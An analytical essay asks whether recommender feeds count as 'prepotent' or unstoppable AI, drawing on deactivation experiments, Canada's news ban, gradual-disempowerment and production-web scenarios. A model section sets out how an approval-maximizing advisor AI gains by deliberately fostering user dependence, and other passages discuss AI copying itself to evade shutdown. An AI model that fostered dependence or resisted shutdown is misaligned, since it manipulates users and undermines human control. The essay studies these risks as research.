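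An effect is persistent if it continues for some time after its cause has stopped, as a broken leg does after a fall. It is irreversible only if people have no way to undo it, as with an amputation. The effects of feeds could persist in people's habits and beliefs, in the networks of accounts they follow, and in institutions such as newsrooms and political parties.

### Habits

Economists call an activity habit-forming if doing it today makes a person do more of it later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026, *Digital addiction*) ran an experiment in 2020 to test whether social media is habit-forming. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

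The paid group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the comparison group, a difference of about 8%.

Three weeks of paid restraint lowered people's use even after the payments ended, so years of use had not fixed their habits for good. About a fifth of the reduction remained after six weeks, although it was fading. But the participants were returning to apps that were still on their phones and that their friends still used. After a complete switch-off they would have nothing to return to, so the habit would probably weaken further.

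The researchers also gave some participants an optional tool for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. 89% used it, and their group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who could easily stick to their plans would have little reason to pay for such a tool.

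Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the reduction from the limits, partly because in the model each day's overuse also raises later use. The effect varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

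The estimate covers web browsers, which people also use for shopping and work. It comes from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, and short videos have become far more popular since then. The estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, more than half of people's use would continue if they had no self-control problems, so habit and temptation are not the main reasons people open these apps.

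### Beliefs after a month or more away

Other experiments paid people to leave a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), an experiment with 2,897 participants, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than before and put a lower money value on it.

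A much larger experiment followed in 2020, as part of the same partnership between Meta and outside academics that tested chronological feeds. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

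The table compares the two experiments. Effects are in standard deviations unless the table gives another unit.

| Outcome of leaving | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | Lower | −0.10 | No significant change in overall knowledge |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
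| Polarization on issues | −0.10 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Well-being or emotional state | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.04 (not significant after correction for multiple tests) |
| Use after the payments ended | Much lower | 23% less time | 15% less time |

The well-being figures for 2020 come from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the same participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The gain from leaving Facebook was less than a quarter of the average gain from psychological interventions, which they estimated at 0.27 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people who left Facebook felt slightly better. Combining its result with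 those of earlier experiments, it estimated an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations.

Unlike the 2018 experiment, the 2020 experiment did not find a reduction in polarization on issues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential campaign exposes people to political opinion whether or not they use Facebook, or that the choice of issues explains the difference. They note that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, the reduction of 0.03 in the table, if it is real, would reverse about a year and a half of growth. Facebook did not exist for more than half of the period between 1978 and 2020, so removing feeds could hardly undo the whole trend.

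Leaving Facebook would not change users' polarization if Facebook had never polarized them, or if it had polarized them years earlier and the effect had lasted. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it does not establish that Facebook has little effect on polarization. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, so some participants had used it for up to 14 years, and five weeks is less than 1% of that time. The experiment on X raises the same problem, since switching its algorithm on changed attitudes but switching it off did not.

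The results on knowledge are also limited, because the questions covered stories that circulated during the break, such as a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. People who had left Facebook were less likely to know about the plot, and also less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. They had probably missed both the news and the rumours. The results show what people learn from Facebook in five weeks, but not whether someone who picked up a false belief there in 2016 would lose it after closing the account.

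Researchers know less about what happened after people were free to return. The main survey in 2020 began on 4 November, the day Meta reactivated the accounts, and ended two weeks later. A survey in December still found no significant effect on whether people thought American elections were free of fraud. Meta's records show that participants' use stayed lower until the end of December, almost two months after the payments ended. No one reports following the participants' attitudes for years.

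The samples were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, but the analysis included fewer than one in 500 of them. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the platform's users, but people who would give up Facebook for $150 may well have been less attached to it than those who refused.

### The accounts people follow

A person who deactivates Facebook and later returns finds the same friends and groups still there. The deactivation experiments therefore could not show what would happen if those connections disappeared.

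If a platform turns off its recommender but stays open, people still follow the accounts they found through it. If the whole platform closes, their network disappears, although they may build a similar one elsewhere, as many people did after national bans.

The networks that feeds helped build would be among their easiest effects to reverse. If a platform had kept the records, it could list the accounts a user first found through a recommendation and offer to remove them all from the user's network. Many users would refuse because they like at least some of those accounts. Their networks would then persist, but they could change their minds later.

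### Newsrooms and parties

Canada has come closest to testing what happens to institutions when a feed stops carrying their work. In June 2023 its parliament passed the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to pay news publishers for using their content. Google received an exemption after agreeing to pay Canadian outlets C$100 million a year. Meta refused to pay, and by 9 August it had removed all news, Canadian and foreign, from Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada, while its recommenders kept running on other content.

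Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared the same weeks in 2023 and 2024 and found little sign that newsrooms that had adapted to Facebook reached readers elsewhere on social media after it dropped them. Of 770 news outlets that were active on social media before the removal, 215 no longer posted on any of the five main platforms a year later, and all but three of these were local. Engagement with Canadian news fell by 85% on Facebook and Instagram and by 22% on YouTube. It rose by 24% on TikTok, but the total for all five platforms fell by 43%.

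An outlet that stops posting on social media may still print a newspaper or run a website, and some of these outlets might have stopped posting anyway because the industry was struggling. The figures also don't measure whether the remaining newsrooms changed their stories or headlines once Facebook stopped rewarding them. They suggest that many local outlets had relied so heavily on Facebook that they had no audience elsewhere.

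Readers changed even less. According to a survey by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, 86% of Canadians still used Facebook or Instagram at least monthly, and only 22% knew that Meta had removed the news. Most users of each platform said they still got news there. Some were seeing screenshots of articles. The number of these screenshots in political discussion groups tripled within four months, and they drew as much engagement as links to news had before.

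Political activity on Facebook also continued much as before. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) examined Facebook's first months without news, using posts from 183 political and other non-news pages and 589 political or local groups, according to Nieman Lab. Engagement with political pages and groups did not change, although removing news had weakened news outlets' place on the platform. Politicians kept using Meta's platforms to reach voters, who now saw less professional reporting alongside the politicians' posts.

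More than three years later, news is still missing from Meta's platforms, although the Canadian government and Meta both say they want it back. Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content* reports that in early 2026 a spokeswoman for the responsible minister said the government was looking at how to bring it back. Meta wanted an exemption from the law. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the two were close to an agreement before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August 2026. In November the minister declined to discuss the talks with Meta.

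Meta could make news visible again by changing its software, but local outlets would find it harder to recover because they would have to win back readers and perhaps hire someone to run their pages. Some effects of the removal may therefore last after it ends, though money and work could largely repair them.

Some political parties had blamed Facebook's ranking for their harsher tone. A useful test would be whether they softened that tone after Facebook cut the weight of reshares in 2020. There appears to be no public study of this, and the results would be hard to interpret because Facebook left the weight on comments high.

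The harsher style may last, because a party that has spent years attacking its opponents online has staff who are good at it and supporters who expect it. The party may also fear that a rival will take advantage if it stops first. But parties drop methods that no longer win votes. If a new ranking rewarded practical proposals, a party that wrote good ones would gain, and others would have reason to copy it.

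### Why a whole society could respond differently

The deactivation experiments removed more than a recommender. People who left Facebook also lost its groups, event invitations and family photographs, though they could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. Some of the effects in the table may come from losing these features rather than the ranking. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so a platform can affect people without ranking posts.

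The participants also still had access to other recommenders. People who left Instagram spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, about half the 16 minutes a day that the comparison group spent on Instagram. Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Instagram shifted all the time they saved to other phone apps, and people who left Facebook shifted most of it. The experiments therefore come closer to measuring the effect of switching apps than the effect of living without feeds.

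Like the feed experiments, these studies miss effects that would occur only if everyone's use changed at once. Allcott and colleagues warn that eliminating Facebook or Instagram altogether could change how people get information and what news outlets cover, effects their experiment could not measure. No one has observed a society before and after a complete switch-off, because national bans have left other recommenders running.

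### From persistent to irreversible

Critch and Krueger require that people be unable to stop or reverse the transformation. It makes more sense to read "reverse" as bringing whatever has changed back to roughly its earlier state than as recreating the world exactly as it would have been. Under the stricter reading, no technology's effects would be reversible, so the condition would exclude nothing.

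By that standard, an effect can outlast its cause and still be reversible, because people can do more than remove the cause. Someone who breaks a leg skiing, for example, needs a cast as well as a break from skiing. Political hostility might persist after the feeds are switched off, but the experiments that moved hostile posts down the feed suggest that a different ranking can reduce it a little. Schools, reporters and politicians could also try to reduce it. Nobody knows whether they would succeed on a large scale, but even if switching off the feeds didn't work, that wouldn't show that every other remedy would fail.

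Some effects of feeds may already be irreversible. Facebook's recommender probably widened the audience for people inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and if it contributed to any of the killings, no later change to the ranking can undo them. Feeds may also affect elections, whose results are less permanent. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook may have shifted votes in 2020 by the equivalent of 1.3% of Donald Trump's voters switching to Joe Biden, though the result narrowly missed their threshold for significance. If a feed tips an election, nobody can rerun it, but voters can usually remove the winner a few years later, and a new government can repeal many of the old one's laws.

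These losses, however grave, would not make recommenders prepotent. The same change must be both irreversible and large enough to meet the condition on size, so a small irreversible effect combined with a large reversible one does not qualify.

The effects could become harder to reverse with time. A local newspaper can resume posting after a year's break, but if it closes, it loses its reporters, its archive and its readers' trust. People who have only known ranked feeds may also find it harder to imagine wanting an unranked one. If dependence lasted for generations and nobody remained who knew how to do without the technology, a persistent effect might become irreversible. But ranked feeds are only about twenty years old, and most of the editors, campaigners and voters who managed without them are still alive.

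## Does being hard to stop make recommenders unstoppable, and where does the comparison fail?

People who call recommenders unstoppable could mean any of four things:

1. Nobody has the physical means to switch them off.
2. People could not stop them even if everyone agreed to.
3. People will not agree to stop them under present incentives.
4. People cannot undo what they have done.

Something can be unstoppable in one of these senses but not in another. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and gave up 13 years later, although the trade could have ended at any time if drinkers and smugglers had agreed to stop. Sailors could have stopped killing dodos before the species died out, but its extinction can't be reversed.

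### Four readings of "unstoppable"

Recommenders can be physically stopped. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet, and Facebook and Instagram went down worldwide for about six hours. The recommenders did nothing to prevent the outage, and engineers had to bring them back. Governments have also blocked platforms deliberately, and India has done so permanently. Critch and Krueger note that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly any present-day machine if they wished. Their exception is the internet, because it has no owner. That exception doesn't cover large recommenders, which run on the internet but all have owners.

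People might be unable to stop a technology even if it had an off switch and everyone agreed to use it. They might not know which machines to turn off, might find out too late, or might starve without what the machines provide. Recommenders create none of these obstacles. If everyone agreed to stop them, engineers would replace the ranking code, users would not look for a substitute and no rival would offer one. Some people would lose income and users would have to change their habits, but food, water and electricity would still be available.

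Recommenders look much harder to stop if we ask what people will agree to under present incentives. Profits, competition from rival feeds and politicians' own need to reach voters all discourage agreement. Still, people sometimes agree despite such pressures. Critch and Krueger give the example of CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against them in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell other chemicals, much as platforms could rank posts differently. But governments have less reason to act quickly on feeds, because the evidence of harm is weaker.

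Any deaths that Facebook's recommender contributed to in Myanmar cannot be undone. But no known irreversible effect of recommenders is close to the scale that the definition of prepotent AI requires.

That definition uses the readings about unanimous agreement and undoing effects. A lack of physical means matters only as one reason a united group might fail. If people could stop the transformation in time, the system would not be prepotent, but once the transformation is complete, they can only try to reverse it. Recommenders come closest to being unstoppable in the one sense the definition excludes by assuming unanimity, which is that incentives keep people from stopping them.

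### Owners, suppliers and plans

Unlike the internet as a whole, recommenders have identifiable owners. A judge can name them, fine them and order changes to their software, as judges in Amsterdam and New Mexico have done. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could end engagement ranking on Facebook and Instagram, but his decision would not bind other companies. A handful of companies supply most people's feeds for now, though ownership could become less clear. Bluesky lets outsiders build and run their own feeds, and a court could hardly order thousands of hobbyists to change theirs.

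Recommenders also need staff, servers, advertisers and people's posts, but the individuals who provide these have less power than one might expect. Elon Musk cut Twitter's staff from nearly 8,000 to about 1,500 within months of buying the company, and the feed kept running. More than 1,000 companies joined an advertising boycott of Facebook in July 2020, but Facebook's revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier because millions of other businesses kept buying ads. When a popular creator leaves YouTube, viewers have more time for the others. A platform can replace almost any one of the people it depends on but could not replace all of them, so people have a great deal of power over the feeds collectively but very little individually.

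Recommenders also don't plan against being shut down. The ranking model has no representation of a court or an off switch. Planning is not central to the definition, since the virus that Critch and Krueger use as an illustration has no plans either. But it makes a large difference in practice, because a system that planned ahead could copy itself elsewhere before an order arrived. X's recommender could do nothing about Brazil's block. The company resisted, but it had money and customers to lose, and it gave in after a few weeks.

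### Do recommenders gather resources?

Another trait that people fear in advanced AI is a tendency to gather resources. In a mathematical model from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), an AI that can only give advice gathers a resource, the user's reliance on it. This complicates the apparent difference between advanced AI and recommenders, which don't buy servers or open bank accounts.

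In the model, ε (epsilon) is the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1. The rest is what the user would have done anyway. After each exchange, reliance changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ (delta) measures how quickly reliance fades. If a user's reliance ε is 0.2 and nothing fades, a message with η = 0.1 raises it to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28.

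The advisor's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on the advisor more approve of it more. In each exchange, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, the worse answer lowers approval by 0.1 immediately but raises a new user's reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval to every later exchange. Each exchange counts 5% less than the one before.

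Suppose the advisor can build the user's reliance in the first exchange at a loss of 0.1. The later gains add up to 0.097 if the session lasts 15 exchanges, which is too little to make up for the loss, but to 0.102 if it lasts 16. An advisor that maximizes approval would therefore start to encourage dependence if sessions grew from 15 exchanges to 16, even though its abilities and its reward for each exchange stayed the same. If the relationship had no end, it would go on encouraging dependence for 64 exchanges, until the user followed about 47% of its advice. Oberman calls this the advisor's counterpart to acquiring resources, because the influence it has now helps it gain more.

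People can come to rely on a feed much as they rely on an advisor. A ranking model that predicts only the next action resembles an advisor whose sessions last for one exchange, so its training doesn't reward building reliance, whereas training a recommender on months of engagement can reward it. Engineers can also produce reliance by keeping whichever version raises daily use, even if no model is trained to build it. It is therefore too simple to say that recommenders gather nothing, since they can gather users' reliance.

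But reliance is a weaker resource than money or factories, because users can withdraw it. People whom researchers paid to cut their social-media use in 2020 were still using it less six weeks after the payments ended. If all users suddenly agreed to stop using feeds, the resource would disappear.

Oberman also examines two safeguards. An externally enforced limit on reliance caps how much more control a user can lose. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard undoes what the user has already done on the advisor's advice. The limit is also politically difficult, for feeds as much as for advisors, because the people who would set and enforce it are users themselves.

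### Redrawing the boundary of the system

All these differences concern the software, but one can reply that the software is only part of a larger system that includes the company running it. Meta can lobby Congress, for example, even though its ranking model can't.

Most of the differences disappear if we count the company as part of the system, because the company plans, hires lawyers and spends its profits on more servers. But Critch and Krueger count only *automated* decision-making units as parts of an AI system, so a company counts only to the extent that software makes its decisions. At Facebook, people set the weights in the ranking formula, so that decision falls outside the system.

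All the platforms' recommenders counted together, without the people, do fit the definition. Together they can have effects that no single owner intended. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. Closing one service achieves so little because the others keep running. But the collection is no better at defending itself than a single recommender, because people still do the lobbying and file the lawsuits.

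Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, considers processes rather than sets of machines. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

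According to Critch, a process this robust probably has a control loop that keeps it going. In a market, the loop is competitive pressure. Slow producers lose business to fast ones, so production speeds up no matter which firms survive. His examples are automated companies and wars, but recommenders fit the pattern well. Rivals' feeds replaced TikTok's in India, and when MySpace declined, its users moved to Facebook.

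Critch concludes that shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a harmful process, and may be harder than changing the structure around it. The New Mexico judge reasoned similarly when he left the question of infinite scroll to legislators. But this also gives reason to think people can stop the process, since a rule that applied to all companies would remove much of the competitive pressure.

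It is less clear that such a process is AI, since one way of explaining it doesn't require a computer. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, commented under the name tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular agents do. He would look at the market's structure, including whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

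Companies competed for attention long before recommenders existed, and they would continue to do so without them. In the 1890s, human editors at New York newspapers chose crime, scandal and exaggerated war news to attract readers, and television networks later competed for ratings. The market therefore accounts for most of the persistence of today's feeds. The recommender accounts for their scale and precision, because no staff of editors could make a separate selection for each of several billion people many times a day.

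| What we count as the system | Could people stop it by agreeing? | What keeps it going? | Is it an AI system by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform's recommender | Yes, with a change to its software | Its owner's profits | Yes |
| All platforms' recommenders | Yes, if every owner made the change | Rivals replace any that stop | Yes |
| The companies, including their people | Yes | Investors, users and political allies | Only the automated parts |
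| Competition for attention | Yes, while everyone kept to the agreement | Anyone can gain by breaking the agreement | No, though it uses AI |

Each successive row of the table describes something harder to stop in practice but less like AI. No row describes an AI that people couldn't stop even if they agreed to. Combining the persistence of the bottom row with the label "AI" from the top row conflates two different things.

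### The production web and gradual disempowerment

The wider boundary would describe AI better if software took over the roles that people now fill. Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" describes how an economy of autonomous corporations might arise in this way. Companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it do the managers' jobs. Another version of the software does the work of engineers and improves the original. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people, and companies that insist on human workers fail. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else.

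For a long time the change is pleasant, because goods become cheap and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. But the firms' objectives are opaque, because the software learned them by imitating business leaders. As the firms stop needing people, they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell compare this closed economy to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect.

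In his 2021 essay, Critch varies the details to show that competition leads to the same result each time. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. Banks either fall behind the automated companies or automate to keep up.

Speed and competition alone don't lead to the story's outcome, because a fully automated company could still obey its owners, pay them its profits and warn them that the air was running out. Something must also weaken the owners' control. For instance, they might let the software act without consulting them because rivals that skip such checks move faster. That is plausible, but it is a further assumption, and owners who could make binding agreements with one another might keep the checks.

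The endings also differ in whether the production web is unstoppable. In the best case that Critch and Russell describe, people shut the companies down, which causes decades of hardship and possibly famine. The production web would then not have been prepotent. In one of the 2021 versions, governments hold back because they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Part of that obstacle is disagreement among people, which the definition does not count. The web clearly meets the definition only if its facilities are so well defended, or so necessary to life, that even a united humanity could not close them.

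Recommenders are far from a closed loop. If all users left, the feeds would soon earn almost nothing, whereas the companies in the production web would keep operating.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of national output and consumer spending for about 70%. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to look after its people than one that needs them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

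Kulveit and colleagues mention recommenders as a mild, early case. Creators already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms, and A/B tests and recommenders have made content more addictive. But by the paper's standard, recommenders have displaced people from only part of culture. Software now does much of the selecting that editors used to do, but people still make the posts and do the watching that advertisers pay for.

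Entrenchment does not count as prepotence now, but this account helps explain why it could matter to prepotence later. People who can stop a harmful trend may fail to agree on action for so long that they lose the power to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the trend continues, because companies could use the wealth they gain from AI to influence laws and public opinion. They think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

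Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organize and fight over new technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

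The criticism is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They discuss whether governments could protect people from harmful cultural change, and warn that a state with the power to do so would be harder to hold to account. Jedlička does not claim that resistance always succeeds, and he lists lock-in and emotional attachment among the forces that will shape how AI spreads.

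The history of recommenders partly supports each side. Opposition grew along with the feeds and led to age limits, lawsuits and a settlement that restricts teenagers' use. A forecast that simply extended the trend of the 2010s would have missed this. But opposition has not so far ended engagement ranking, which remains the default for most adults.

### Is the unanimity condition too strict?

One might object that the definition sets an impossible standard. It hardly matters what people could do if they agreed unanimously, because they never have, and a technology can ruin the world while they argue about it.

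The wording of the condition partly answers this objection. Critch and Krueger ask whether *any* collective of people, not necessarily all of humanity, could stop the technology if its members agreed. For recommenders, a fairly small collective might be enough. The governments of the United States and China have authority over the owners of most of the world's largest feeds, including those of Meta, YouTube, X, ByteDance and Kuaishou. If both governments ordered an end to engagement ranking and their courts upheld the order, most of it would stop. The directors of perhaps a dozen companies could achieve the same without any law, though investors would probably try to replace them. Recommenders would therefore not count as unstoppable even under a much weaker condition, which required only that the two governments together could not halt the technology.

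Without the unanimity clause, many ordinary industries would also count as unstoppable. Alcohol outlasted Prohibition, and gambling, junk food and advertising all have companies that profit from them, customers who would miss them and politicians who defend them. If "unstoppable" described every business with that kind of support, it would no longer identify a special danger of AI.

The clause also separates two problems that need different remedies. If people cannot agree to stop a technology, they can keep trying laws, treaties, compensation and persuasion even after it is in use. But if a technology could become impossible to stop even by agreement, they have to act before it does. Defining one word to cover both problems would make it harder to see which kind of action is urgent.

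The clause has a weakness that is especially relevant to recommenders. It assumes that everyone suddenly agrees, so it leaves out anything a technology does to prevent agreement. For example, a very persuasive system could keep half the population convinced that it was harmless. If disagreement were the only thing keeping people from stopping the system, it would still count as stoppable under the clause, even if nobody ever managed to stop it.

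This complicates Critch and Krueger's suggestion that a system could become prepotent through its ability to manipulate nations. Persuasion alone would not be enough, but their route can still work because the nations they have in mind cede control of their resources. A system that held those resources might use them to protect itself after people were no longer persuaded.

The condition might be better if it depended on whether people could reach an agreement, given what the technology does to their beliefs. Recommenders would probably not be unstoppable by that standard either, because experiments with feeds have found small effects on opinion, and people have organized against social-media companies while using their products. But applying the revised condition would at least require evidence about persuasion, which is irrelevant under the present one.

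### What would bring recommenders closer

Most changes that would make recommenders harder to stop would entrench them further without bringing them closer to meeting the definition of unstoppable. A united humanity could still shut them down unless they could physically resist or people needed them to survive.

Feeds would no longer depend on human creators if software produced their content by itself. One early sign is Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos that Meta opened in September 2025, although people still ask for the videos and watch them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what share of widely consumed content comes mainly from AI rather than people. If that share became very large, creators could no longer threaten a platform by leaving it, but viewers and advertisers still could.

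A feed could run without people only if machines replaced the audience as well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human creators may come to cater mainly to AI consumers of culture. Software can already watch videos and click on advertisements, but advertisers regard this as fraud and try not to pay for it. They might pay to reach AI agents that controlled large budgets and chose purchases based on what they saw in feeds. Even then, the money would come from people unless the agents earned it themselves, as the companies in the production web do.

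Recommenders would meet the definition more directly if essential institutions lost the ability to work without the feed. Critch and Russell compare dependence on AI to the dependence of certain ants on acacia trees. The ants feed on the trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and have to protect them. The Canadian news outlets that stopped posting after Meta removed news are a weak example of this dependence, since they lost an audience but not necessarily the ability to publish.

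The 2021 Facebook outage was a wider test of dependence, though it lasted only six hours. Businesses lost sales, and people who relied on WhatsApp could not call or message one another. WhatsApp has no comparable ranked feed, so much of the disruption had little to do with recommenders. An emergency service or health ministry that could reach the public only through ranked posts would be a more worrying sign, but even it would depend more on the platform than on the recommender, because a chronological feed would still carry its messages.

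People could also lose the skills they would need to manage without the software. Critch and Krueger call this human enfeeblement and recommend tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills to catch any widespread decline. In 2020 they found that much of the research on how the internet and media affect health was observational, which made it hard to tell causes from coincidences. A fall in attention spans would not by itself show that feeds were responsible. It would make feeds unstoppable only if people became unable to organize a shutdown or live without the service.

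Recommenders could also learn to act in ways that preserve their influence. No public evidence shows that a live feed has done this, but the risk would grow if a platform merged its feed with an AI assistant that remembered each user for years and learned from their approval. That system would be much closer to the advisor in Oberman's model, whose incentive to build reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts, not on its intelligence.
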